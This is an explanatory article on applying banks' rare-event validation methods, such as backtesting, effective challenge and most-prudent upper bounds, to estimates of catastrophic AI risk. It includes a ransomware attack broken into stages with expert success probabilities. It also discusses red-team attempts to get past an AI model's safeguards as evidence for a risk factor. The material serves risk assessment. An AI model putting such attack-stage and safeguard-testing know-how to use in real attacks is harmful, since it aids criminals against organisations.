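# Using Banks' Rare-Event Validation Methods on Estimates of Catastrophic AI Risk

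## How do banks check a risk model when the event it predicts has hardly ever happened?

Banks estimate the probability of events they have seldom or never seen, such as a top-rated government failing to repay its debt or a fraud large enough to ruin the bank. Because they can't wait for such an event to test an estimate, banks and their supervisors (the public agencies that inspect them) have developed ways to check its reasoning, data and use beforehand. Anyone who estimates the yearly chance that an advanced AI model will contribute to a catastrophe, such as an attack that kills thousands of people, faces a similar problem. A developer may rely on that estimate when deciding whether to release the model, but there is no history of such catastrophes to check it against.

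Here, a risk estimate is a stated probability, or range of probabilities, that a defined harm occurs within a defined period. A risk model is the method that produces the estimate from data, assumptions and judgement, and can be anything from a statistical formula to a panel of experts with a spreadsheet. Validation is independent checking of whether the risk model is sound, performs as expected and stays within its limits. Checking the estimate is separate from checking whether the AI model is safe, since the estimate could be worthless even if the AI model is harmless.

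### Why banks need the probability of a rare loss

A bank lends out mostly other people's money. Suppose it has made $100 million of loans, using $92 million from depositors and $8 million from shareholders. The $8 million is the bank's capital. Shareholders bear losses first, so if bad loans cost the bank $5 million, the depositors' money is intact, but if they cost it $10 million, the bank loses all its capital and $2 million of the depositors' money.

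The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and supervisors, sets the international standard for how bad a year a bank's capital should cover. Zimper reports in a paper on the rule that the committee's confidence level for absorbing annual losses is 99.9 per cent, which means capital should cover the year's losses in all but one year in a thousand. To meet that standard, a bank has to know the size of the loss it would exceed only once in a thousand years, and no bank has a thousand comparable years of records.

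Default risk, the risk that a borrower fails to repay, is the easier part to check. Suppose a bank has lent $1 million to each of 1,000 small firms, and about 20 of them fail in a typical year. The yearly probability of default is then about 2 per cent. If the bank usually loses 40 per cent of what a failed firm owes, the expected loss on each loan is 0.02 × 0.40 × $1 million, or $8,000 a year. The Basel II rules of 2004 let banks that met certain conditions use their own estimates of such quantities as main inputs when calculating how much capital they had to hold (Basel Committee, *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions*, 2005). This gives banks a reason to prefer low estimates, because a lower probability of default generally means they can hold less capital.

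Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events such as fraud and cyberattack. One example is an employee who hides trading losses for years. Banks see card fraud every day and can count it, but ruinous frauds are too rare for counts to be useful. The Basel Committee's capital rules no longer let banks use their own models of operational losses to calculate how much capital they must hold.

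In its *Update on work of the Accord Implementation Group related to validation*, the Basel Committee called validating the systems that produce these credit-risk inputs one of the greatest challenges of Basel II for both banks and supervisors.

### Why a clean record proves so little

The obvious way to check a risk model is backtesting, which means comparing its past forecasts with what happened. This works well for a trading desk because each day produces a new result, so errors show up quickly. Suppose a model forecasts that the desk will lose more than $10 million on one trading day in 100. Over a year of 250 trading days, the bank should see two or three such days. If it sees ten, the forecast is almost certainly wrong, because if the forecast were correct and the days were independent of one another, ten or more such losses would occur in fewer than one year in a thousand.

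Suppose two analysts disagree about the yearly chance of a ruinous fraud. One puts it at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 100. The bank then goes ten years without such a fraud. The probability of that is 0.999^10, or about 0.990, if the first analyst is right, and 0.99^10, or about 0.904, if the second is. The fraud-free decade is therefore only about 1.09 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one. A manager who initially gave each analyst a 50 per cent chance of being right should now give the first about 52 per cent.

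The two estimates differ by a factor of ten, and a decade of evidence hardly separates them. Longer records do better, but slowly:

| Years without a loss | Probability if the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000 | Probability if the yearly chance is 1 in 100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.904 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.366 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 0.741 | 0.049 | 15 |

Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 would take about 331 years. That figure assumes the yearly chance stays constant, which is implausible for a bank over three centuries.

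The bank would learn most from a single loss, the event it is trying to prevent. If exactly one ruinous fraud occurred in the ten years, that record would be about nine times as likely under the riskier figure as under the safer one.

Backtesting works better when a bank has many separate exposures. The 1,000 small firms provide 10,000 firm-years of data in a decade. A yearly default probability of 1 in 1,000 implies about 10 defaults in that data, and 1 in 100 implies about 100, so the bank can easily tell which estimate is closer. What bankers call low-default portfolios fall between the small firms and the single ruinous fraud. *The Data Challenge of Calculating Risk of Default Under Basel II* (The Global Treasurer, 2006) gives loans to national governments, regional and local governments, large corporations and other banks as typical examples.

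A record with no defaults can help a bank rule out a high default rate, but it does little to distinguish between two low ones. A bank that lends to 40 governments collects 400 government-years of data in a decade. If none of them defaults, that record is about 37 times as likely if the yearly chance of default is 1 in 1,000 as if it is 1 in 100, so the bank can more or less rule out the higher figure. But the record is only about 1.4 times as likely at 1 in 10,000 as at 1 in 1,000, and the choice may well be between those two figures for the safest borrowers. Even these ratios overstate the strength of the evidence, because governments tend to default in the same crises, and 400 linked observations carry less information than 400 independent ones.

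Banks raised enough questions about portfolios with few defaults that the Basel Committee published a newsletter on them, *Validation of low-default portfolios in the Basel II Framework* (2005). For sectors where banks have too little internal data for robust statistics, The Global Treasurer pointed to qualitative checks, which are possible even when no borrower has defaulted. These cover how the bank designed the risk model, how good its data are and whether the bank itself relies on the results.

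### How US supervisors set out validation in 2011

The best-known guidance on checking banks' models was issued on 4 April 2011 by the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of its cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The detail is in the attachment, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The agencies' definition of a model included methods whose inputs come partly or wholly from expert judgement, provided that the output is a quantity, so it would cover a probability of AI catastrophe drawn from a panel of specialists.

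The agencies divided validation into three parts. In the first, the evaluation of conceptual soundness, validators examine how the bank designed and built the risk model. They examine its assumptions, check whether the data represent the bank's situation, compare the approach with alternatives and vary the inputs to see how much the output changes. For the loans to 40 governments, a validator might ask why defaults from decades ago on another continent count as evidence about today's borrowers, and how the estimate changes without them. If a small change in one input raises the output fivefold, the risk model may be unstable. Validators can do all of this before any government defaults.

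In ongoing monitoring, the second part, the bank checks that the risk model still suits the conditions in which it is used. Products, clients and markets change, and the quality of the incoming data may change too. The Federal Reserve and OCC also told banks to track how often staff override the output, since frequent overrides often mean that the risk model needs revision. Monitoring also includes benchmarking, which compares the risk model's estimates with those from other data or methods. A close match is some evidence for the risk model, but the regulators warned banks against taking false comfort from it. This warning is especially relevant to rare events, where two risk models may give similar estimates only because both rely on the same few cases or experts.

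The third part, outcomes analysis, compares outputs with actual results and includes backtesting. The agencies wanted the test to cover a period that the developers had not used in building the risk model. They also recognised that forecasts over long horizons take years to test, so they asked for early-warning measures that begin very shortly after first use. A lender might track late payments and credit downgrades, which are more common than defaults and usually come before them. The agencies called such measures important complements to backtesting but said that they do not replace it. A surge in late payments can show that a risk estimate is too low, but to get from there to a probability of ruin, the bank must assume how often late payments lead to ruin, and it lacks the data to check that assumption.

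Validation depends on who does the checking as much as on the method. The Federal Reserve and OCC's guiding principle was effective challenge, meaning critical review by people who can find a risk model's limitations and get it changed. It depends on incentives (reviewers should have no stake in a favourable verdict), competence (they need the technical skill to dispute the developers' choices) and influence (someone senior has to act on what they find). As evidence of influence, the agencies suggested looking for actual cases in which validation led a bank to change a risk model or its use of one, which is a more demanding test than checking the reviewers' position on an organisation chart.

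The agencies were wary of leaving validation to the people who use a model's output, because users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. When the event is rare, this bias goes uncorrected for a long time, because an estimate of risk that is too low frees up capital every year and looks right after every year without a loss. For much the same reason, the agencies described validation as an important check in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic.

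They also said that a bank without enough data for the usual tests should pay even more attention to a risk model's limitations when deciding whether to use the model at all, and should inform senior management fully about them. According to the Federal Reserve's cover letter, senior management should respond with suitable mitigating steps, which can include adjusting the model's output, restricting its use, relying on other approaches or adding other compensating controls. The attachment warns that an adjustment may look conservative without being so. If validators find faults too severe to fix within the model's framework, the bank should reject the model.

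In the case of the two analysts, a bank following the instruction might tell its directors that it cannot settle whether the yearly chance of a ruinous fraud is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. It might then refuse to cut capital because of the lower figure, cap the size of any single payment and require a second person to approve large ones. These steps make sense under either estimate. The same approach would give an AI developer rules about what it may do with an estimate of catastrophe, but it would not make the estimate more accurate.

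### The 2026 revision and what it leaves out

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). SR 26-2 keeps the three parts of validation. It also keeps effective challenge, now assigned to people with the expertise, independence and organisational standing to bring about changes.

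The revised guidance omits much of the earlier detail. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell compared the two texts in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and found that the agencies had dropped the call for a review at least once a year, cut a long discussion of independence to a phrase and narrowed the definition of a model. The new definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and no longer contains the sentence about inputs from expert judgement. The agencies still recommend testing that judgement against outcomes where a risk model relies on it heavily. They also keep a shorter version of the instruction about missing data, for cases in which a bank has to use a risk model before validation is complete. The bank should then attend to the limitations, tell the people concerned and set controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

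The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies wrote that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that ignoring it will not in itself bring supervisory criticism, although they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor management of these risks. As Sullivan & Cromwell point out, the 2011 guidance was also formally non-binding, but its references to "supervisory expectations" left banks unsure how supervisors would treat a departure from it. An AI developer that adopted these principles today would be borrowing good practice but could not claim to meet a legal standard, because the guidance does not set one even for banks.

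In a footnote, the agencies also excluded generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions towards a goal, from the scope of SR 26-2. They called both "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's own notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced plans to ask for information about banks' use of such systems. On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for the examiners who inspect banks. It uses "super intelligence" as a new official name for what the law already called artificial intelligence. The framework suggests judging risk by the consequences of failure. For example, a simple program with authority to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated one that only helps with internal drafting. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, noted in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026)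 that the framework creates no new expectations for banks and treats certain principles of model risk management as possibly "instructive" for AI.

The footnote in SR 26-2 that excludes generative AI concerns AI as a tool that banks use. If a bank has a language model summarise loan applications, the validator has to find out whether the summaries are reliable. For an estimate that a new AI model has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe, the validator has to find out which routes to catastrophe the estimators considered, what data they had and whose judgement filled the gaps. The risk model behind that figure may be a diagram and a set of expert answers, with no generative AI involved. The exclusion therefore counts neither for nor against validating such an estimate. The agencies were writing about financial losses at banks and had no reason to consider the matter.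 Their stated reason for the exclusion, that generative AI is new and changing fast, is still relevant in one respect, because the AI model being assessed is just as new and is changing just as fast.

### Four tools for thin data

Banks and their supervisors have also developed more specific tools for events with little or no record. A margin of conservatism is an amount that a bank adds to a risk estimate to cover statistical error and known weaknesses in its data or method. For expert scenarios, a bank asks specialists to describe severe losses it has not yet suffered and to estimate their likelihood or size. The structured procedure for collecting these judgements is called expert elicitation. A reverse stress test starts from a defined failure, such as the bank's collapse, and works back to the plausible circumstances that would cause it. Pooled incident data are records of losses, incidents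 and near misses that several organisations share because each has too few of its own.

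## How are AI catastrophe estimates made, and what can be checked before any catastrophe?

To use any of these tools, a validator must know how the estimate was made. Leading AI developers mostly manage risk without stating a probability of catastrophe. They test an AI model's capabilities, such as finding flaws in software, and add safeguards once a capability reaches a set level. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that these tests measure only the source of a risk. An AI model that is good at hacking may do little damage if few criminals use it or their targets are well defended.

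One way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. Assuming business as usual, they put the chance of a catastrophe within five years, such as one killing more than a million people, at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24. Validators can do more with an estimate built from separate steps, because they can check each step separately.

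### What the law requires

Regulators already want developers to assess catastrophic risk, but they have mostly left the method open. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have to model and estimate "systemic" risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. They should use "state of the art" methods, but the Code does not define the phrase. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists have no consensus on what the state of the art is.

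California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is more specific about the size of the harm. According to Jackson and colleagues, it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and it requires developers to publish assessments of such risks. The threshold determines which events count, but developers still have to choose how to estimate their probability. Two companies could therefore assess similar AI models by different methods and publish figures that nobody can sensibly compare.

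### Building an estimate in six steps

Murray and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, set out a full method for producing such figures. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to cyberattacks.

The first step is to choose scenarios. The team sorted attacks by attacker, target and type, which gave hundreds of combinations. They kept those that were realistic, had happened often and seemed likely to get worse with AI. After several rounds with four cybersecurity experts, they had nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The total excludes attacks outside these nine scenarios.

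Next, they broke each scenario into four factors:

Expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

They split the chance of success further using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups what hackers do into 14 kinds of step. An attack succeeds only if every step in the scenario succeeds, so the experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds assuming the previous one has, and the team multiplies the results.

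The third step is to estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. One scenario concerns ransomware gangs of about ten people that break into small and medium-sized companies, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand money. The baseline looks like this:

| Factor | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
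| Getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Finding valuable files and systems | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collecting data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keeping remote control | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Getting the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
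| Getting the ransom paid | 15% | 30% | 50% |

The low and high figures are the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the team thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the true value was below the low figure and a 5 per cent chance that it was above the high one. The most likely values for the nine technical steps multiply to about 6.4 per cent, so ten gangs making 200 attempts each would complete about 128 attacks a year, and about 38 victims would pay.

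For the fourth step, the team looked for a measurable indicator of how much an AI model could help an attacker. From more than 20 sets of test tasks, or benchmarks, they chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. In October 2025 the best AI systems solved about 55 per cent of Cybench and 12.5 per cent of BountyBench. The team avoided benchmarks that AI models had nearly completed, because once every new model scores close to 100 per cent, nobody can tell from the scores which would help an attacker more.

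In the fifth step, experts estimate how AI changes each factor. The team picked about five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, it asked experts to suppose that the gang could freely use an AI model and that this task was the hardest the model could reliably solve. The experts then estimated how likely the gang was to complete a given step of its attack. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached answered for the ransomware scenario. Each gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and a level of confidence in the range, then discussed the answers with the others and estimated again. This took so long that the team had a language model play five kinds of expert for the other eight scenarios.

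Finally, a computer combines the experts' answers by Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, it picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies the values. The results of many runs form a distribution of expected yearly damage, whose spread represents how unsure the experts are, not how much damage might vary from year to year.

The ranges affect the average as well as the spread. For quantities such as the number of attempts, Murray and colleagues used a distribution whose mean is (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6. With a minimum of 50, a most likely value of 200 and a maximum of 650, the mean is 250.

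### Results from the nine cyberattack scenarios

The team compared the baseline with the best AI systems of October 2025 and with a hypothetical system able to do every task in both benchmarks. With the 2025 systems, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. Expected damage was higher still with the hypothetical system. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The experts were also less certain about more capable AI, as one would expect when judging systems that did not yet exist.

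In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected damage fell below the baseline when attackers used the 2025 systems. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found another cause, of a kind that validators can detect without waiting for an attack. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. In the example above, narrowing the range to between 100 and 300 while keeping 200 as the most likely value would cut the mean from 250 to 200. That would reduce expected damage by a fifth, although nobody had given a reason for fewer attempts.

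Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures without further validation, but think the results can help set priorities. Using the results in an SB 53 assessment is also difficult because expected damage is not the same as the chance of a catastrophe. An expected loss of $10 million a year could come from 1,000 attacks costing $10,000 each, with no catastrophe, or from a 1 in 1,000 chance of a single catastrophic attack costing $10 billion. The team acknowledges its method probably underestimates risks in which rare, enormous losses make up much of the total, and recommends modelling those risks separately.

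### An invented claim of 1 in 1,000

To illustrate what a validator can do with a probability of catastrophe, suppose a developer states that each of its deployed AI models has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to an event above the SB 53 threshold. The developer has four model-years without such an event. A model-year is one frontier AI model deployed for one year, so two models deployed for two years each would make four.

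The developer's clean record, like the bank's ten years without a ruinous fraud, is almost no help in estimating the yearly chance of a catastrophe. The record is only 1.04 times as likely if that chance is 1 in 1,000 as if it is 1 in 100. Even if the yearly chance were 1 in 10, the developer would have about a 66 per cent chance of the same record.

The validator therefore has to look at how the developer reached the figure. Suppose the developer multiplied the highest values it considered plausible for four factors: ten serious attempts a year to use an AI model for mass harm, a 10 per cent chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, a 5 per cent chance that an attempt which gets past them is carried out, and a 2 per cent chance that an attack which is carried out passes the SB 53 threshold. The result is 10 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001 such attacks a year.

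### Checks that do not need a catastrophe

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance to ask, among other things, how to validate estimates of catastrophic AI risk. There are no past catastrophes to compare the estimates with, and near misses are poorly documented. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, sources differ widely on the damage. Attacks made without AI, which serve as the baseline, are also becoming harder to identify because attackers are starting to use AI in ways that outsiders cannot see.

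The workshop did not settle what validation standards a risk model must meet to justify relying on it, but it produced several partial substitutes for comparing estimates with outcomes. Murray helped write both the workshop paper and the six-step method, so the paper is not an outside review of that method.

**Checking the workings.** Before turning to those substitutes, a validator can examine the assumptions and data one by one, a check that the US bank regulators placed under conceptual soundness. The ransomware baseline has many to examine. To get ten gangs, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by larger groups. They assumed that about 200 of the affiliates were gangs of the right size, that 40 per cent of these gangs attacked companies of the right size, and that 40 per cent of that group both stole and encrypted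 data. They then multiplied the resulting 32 by 29 per cent, the share of ransomware incidents that began with a software flaw.

A validator might object to the last step because the team applied 29 per cent, a share of incidents, to the number of gangs. If every gang used software flaws in 29 per cent of its attacks, all 32 gangs would belong in the scenario, each with fewer attempts. The total might be similar, but the range for the number of gangs would change.

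The team estimated the number of attempts in three ways, got 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200. To get 350, they divided the number of successful attacks per criminal by a success rate of about 10 per cent. The most likely values in their table imply a rate of 6.4 per cent, which would raise the 350 to about 550. The effect on the final choice may be small, since the team gave most weight to the 150, which they based on how many attacks ten people could manage. Anyone with the published workings can find the discrepancy, and correcting it requires no new data.

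The first substitute on the workshop's list is **sensitivity analysis**, which means varying the inputs to see how much the output changes. In the invented case, doubling any one factor raises the yearly chance to 1 in 500, and doubling all four raises it to about 1 in 63. Suppose specialists' estimates range from 5 to 20 for the number of serious attempts, and from 0.2 to 20 per cent for the chance that an attack passes the SB 53 threshold. The first range can change the result by a factor of 4 and the second by a factor of 100, so the validator should spend most of the available time on the second.

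Testing how much an estimate depends on each input is also part of checking conceptual soundness. It can show that an estimate of 1 in 1,000 depends on one poorly supported number, but not what that number should be. It also doesn't always single out one input. In the nine cyber scenarios, all four main factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so better evidence on any one of them would have left most of the uncertainty unresolved.

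**Stability of factor rankings.** A validator can also check whether the same factors rank as most important when different experts supply the inputs. Jackson and colleagues suggest using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among the factors that jointly produced it. The calculation is simple in a risk model that only multiplies its factors. If AI doubles the number of attempts and makes each attempt four times as likely to succeed, the total rises eightfold. On a logarithmic scale, the attempts account for one third of the increase and the success rate for two thirds.

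If a second panel of experts produced the same order, a developer would have better grounds for working on whatever raises the success rate. A stable order suggests that the risk model is internally coherent, which is also part of conceptual soundness. But both panels would be filling in the same list of factors, so their agreement would not show whether the list omits an important one, such as help from an insider. The order could also stay the same even if every probability were ten times too low.

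**Trials of one component.** Researchers can observe outcomes for some parts of a risk model. In an uplift study, they give one group access to an AI model and another group only the usual tools, then compare how well each does at a task. Suppose a risk model predicts that an AI model will raise beginners' success at breaking into a test network from 10 to 30 per cent. If a trial finds 60 per cent instead, correcting the predicted rate doubles any total that includes it as a factor.

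Comparing a risk model's estimate with the results of a trial comes closest to the outcomes analysis that banks carry out. Jackson and colleagues recommend making this comparison before feeding the results into the risk model, for the same reason that banks backtest on a period the model's developers did not use. Murray and colleagues hope to go further and register their predictions before such trials begin, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards.

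A trial can test only existing AI models, and only in situations that researchers can stage safely and realistically. Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic trial in which a top state intelligence agency attacks its real targets. In the invented case, researchers could measure how often skilled testers get past the safeguards, which would be evidence about the 10 per cent figure. They could not measure how many groups will seriously attempt mass harm next year, or how often a completed attack would kill more than 50 people.

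**Tracking assumptions.** Workshop participants thought it more practical to list every assumption, the evidence for it and the modeller's confidence in it, and to watch for news that undermines any of them. Most thought that events should trigger reviews and that a fixed schedule would not be enough. Such events could include a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or a surprising test result.

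Several assumptions in the method of Murray and colleagues would belong on such a list. They assume that no safeguard limits attackers' use of an AI model's abilities, and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. Both assumptions tend to make the estimate too high. They also treat the number of attackers as independent of the chance of success, which tends to make the estimate too low because an attack that works well may attract more criminals. Suppose there are equally likely to be 10 attackers who succeed 5 per cent of the time or 30 who succeed 15 per cent of the time, and each tries once. Multiplying the average number of attackers, 20, by the average chance of success, 10 per cent, gives 2 successes, but the true average is 2.5. Because there are errors in both directions, nobody can tell from the list alone whether the overall estimate is too high or too low.

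Tracking corresponds to ongoing monitoring of a bank's risk model. It can show that an estimate is out of date, for example because the developer has given its AI model new tools since someone measured the 10 per cent. It doesn't protect against assumptions that people made without noticing.

**Several risk models side by side.** The last substitute is to build several risk models on different assumptions and compare the results. If one gives 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 50, the validator can use the difference to find the assumptions that matter most. Jackson and colleagues add that models with different estimates of a risk can still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most, which may be all a developer needs to know for some decisions.

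Banks call this benchmarking and treat it as part of monitoring. The US regulators' warning about false comfort applies here too, since Murray and colleagues concede that two methods can agree and both be wrong. Weather forecasters partly solve the problem by giving more weight to the models that have predicted best. Nobody can do the same for AI catastrophes, because none of the risk models has a record of predicting them. A developer could report the whole range, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, but it would have no statistical basis for averaging the two figures.

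At best, these checks could ensure that the arithmetic in the hypothetical developer's claim is correct, produce a well-tested figure for the safeguards, and identify the assumptions that would invalidate the claim if they were false. The 5 per cent and 2 per cent figures would still rest mostly on judgement, and an error in either would change the 1 in 1,000 estimate by the same proportion.

### Who builds the estimate and who challenges it

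An AI developer is the natural choice to make the first estimate because it has the best access to its own AI models and test results, but it also has commercial reasons to prefer a low estimate. Some participants in the workshop wanted developers to produce at least the basic risk models, which outside evaluators could then challenge or extend using their own information. Jackson and colleagues also warn that an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it. They propose further research on assigning evaluators to developers at random.

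These arrangements deal with incentives, one of the three conditions for effective challenge at banks. Competence is a separate problem because few people know both AI and the relevant field, such as hacking or biology. The people best qualified to review an estimate may also have supplied its inputs.

Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer's competence by planting errors. They gave a cybersecurity expert a scenario with twelve probabilities, after changing three of them and rewriting the explanations to match. They changed the chance of running malicious code from 50 to 85 per cent, of gaining administrator rights from 70 to 90 per cent, and of collecting data from 90 to 25 per cent. The expert objected to all three changes.

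The result is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one person and one scenario, and the team had warned the expert that some values might be false. On administrator rights, the expert said only that the estimates felt "a little high". The test also measured whether the expert's view was closer to the team's original figures than to the altered ones, and the originals could be wrong too. Still, planting errors is an easy way to test whether reviewers notice them, and a developer could do this with its own reviewers. Checking whether the total is plausible would be a poor substitute, because the three changes partly cancel out and the overall chance of technical success falls only from about 6.4 to 3.9 per cent.

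In the cyber study, one expert reviewed each baseline, and the team usually accepted the changes that experts suggested. This is some evidence that the reviewers had influence, the remaining condition. But they started from the team's finished figures, and Murray and colleagues recognise that this may have drawn them towards those numbers. They suggest having several experts build risk models independently and then reconcile them, which would cost more.

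Outside reviewers also need to see the details of an estimate. Publishing every step and probability in a scenario for mass harm could help someone carry it out, so workshop participants favoured sharing general findings widely and sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies. The public might then see that a developer claims a risk of 1 in 1,000 but have to trust an evaluator's judgement that the reasoning is sound.

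Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An audit can check, for example, whether a company follows its own written procedures. But to validate the claim of 1 in 1,000, an auditor would have to examine the four numbers behind it and the evidence for each. The auditor would also need the authority to make the developer withdraw the claim if the evidence did not support the numbers.

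## Does adding a safety margin to the estimate carry over?

A validator who cannot tell whether a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is right could ask the developer to assume something worse. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice already have to use risk tiers "with built-in safety margins" to judge whether risks are acceptable, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The difficulty is deciding how much to add. Banks can either calculate the highest default rate that is still plausible given a record with no defaults, or add an amount for each known weakness in the estimate.

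### The highest rate a clean record allows

Suppose a bank lends to n borrowers for a year, and each has the same chance p of defaulting, independently of the others. Each borrower gets through the year with probability 1 − p, so the chance that nobody defaults is (1 − p)^n. The bank picks a confidence level c, say 95 per cent. It then rules out every value of p that would have given a year without defaults a chance of less than 1 − c, here 5 per cent. The highest value it cannot rule out satisfies

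(1 − p)^n = 1 − c

and solving for p gives

p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

In *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, Pluto and Tasche (2005) proposed that banks use this upper bound as their estimate when a portfolio has had no defaults. Dividing zero defaults by the number of borrowers would give a default probability of zero, which is not prudent.

In Pluto and Tasche's example, a bank has 800 borrowers, with 100 in its best grade, 400 in the middle and 300 in the weakest, and none defaults in a year. Pluto and Tasche assume only that the bank has ranked the grades correctly by risk. The best grade can then be no riskier than the others, so the worst case for it is that all three are equally risky. In that case all 800 borrowers count as evidence about the best grade, and the upper bound on its default probability is 0.37 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. For the weakest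 grade, the bank can use only that grade's own 300 borrowers, because the ranking doesn't limit how much riskier they are than the rest, and the bound is 0.99 per cent. Pluto and Tasche called this approach "most prudent estimation". Dzidzevičiūtė (2012), in *Estimation of Default Probability for Low Default Portfolios*, compared several methods on data from a Lithuanian credit register and ranked this one among the three most suitable.

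A bound at 95 per cent confidence is the highest rate at which such a clean record would still have had a 1 in 20 chance of occurring. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is lower. The bound also depends heavily on the confidence level. For the best grade, it is 0.09 per cent at 50 per cent confidence and 0.86 per cent at 99.9 per cent. Pluto and Tasche favoured moderate levels, reasoning that the usual method, averaging past default rates, has a similar chance of giving too low a figure, so a very strict standard for portfolios without defaults would be hard to justify.

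The hypothetical AI developer has four model-years without a catastrophe, so n is 4:

| Confidence level | Upper bound after 4 event-free model-years | Event-free model-years needed to support "at most 1 in 1,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.9% | 693 |
| 75% | 29.3% | 1,386 |
| 95% | 52.7% | 2,995 |

Even at 50 per cent confidence, the bound is 159 times the developer's figure. Reaching 2,995 model-years would take about 30 years with 100 frontier models deployed at once. Developers could pool their records to increase n, but they would still have to wait a very long time.

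Banks can avoid confidence bounds by using a Bayesian estimator, which starts from a view of how likely each default rate is and updates it with the record. Tasche (2013) suggested a version in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*. With four model-years, the result depends almost entirely on the starting view. An analyst who initially treats every yearly chance from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely ends up with an average of about 17 per cent. An analyst who considers only chances from 0 to 1 per cent ends up with 0.497 per cent, which sounds much more reassuring, but the record has barely lowered it from the starting average of 0.5 per cent.

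The bound depends only on the confidence level and the number of model-years. A spelling checker that had run for four years without causing a catastrophe would also get 52.7 per cent, so the figure does not indicate how dangerous an AI model is. It also cannot refute the claim of 1 in 1,000, which is well below it. Pluto and Tasche expected their bounds to add little to backtesting at banks for the same reason, since experts' estimates would normally be far lower. But the bound does show that the developer's incident-free record cannot support the claim by itself.

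The formula is more useful for a single part of the estimate, if the developer can test that part many times. Suppose testers make 200 independent attempts to get past an AI model's safeguards and none succeeds. The upper bound on their success rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is 1.5 per cent, well below the 10 per cent the developer assumed. Using 1.5 per cent instead, the developer would calculate a risk of about 1 in 6,700, provided that real attackers are no better than the testers and the other three factors are right.

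### Why linked cases raise the bound

If the 200 test attempts were all variations on ten basic tricks, they might provide little more evidence than ten independent attempts. The bound would then be about 26 per cent instead of 1.5 per cent.

Pluto and Tasche measured this effect for borrowers who depend on the same economy. They assumed a correlation of 12 per cent between changes in different borrowers' asset values, the lowest figure in the Basel II formula for companies. The bound for the best grade rose from 0.37 to 1.31 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and from 0.86 to 5.29 per cent at 99.9 per cent.

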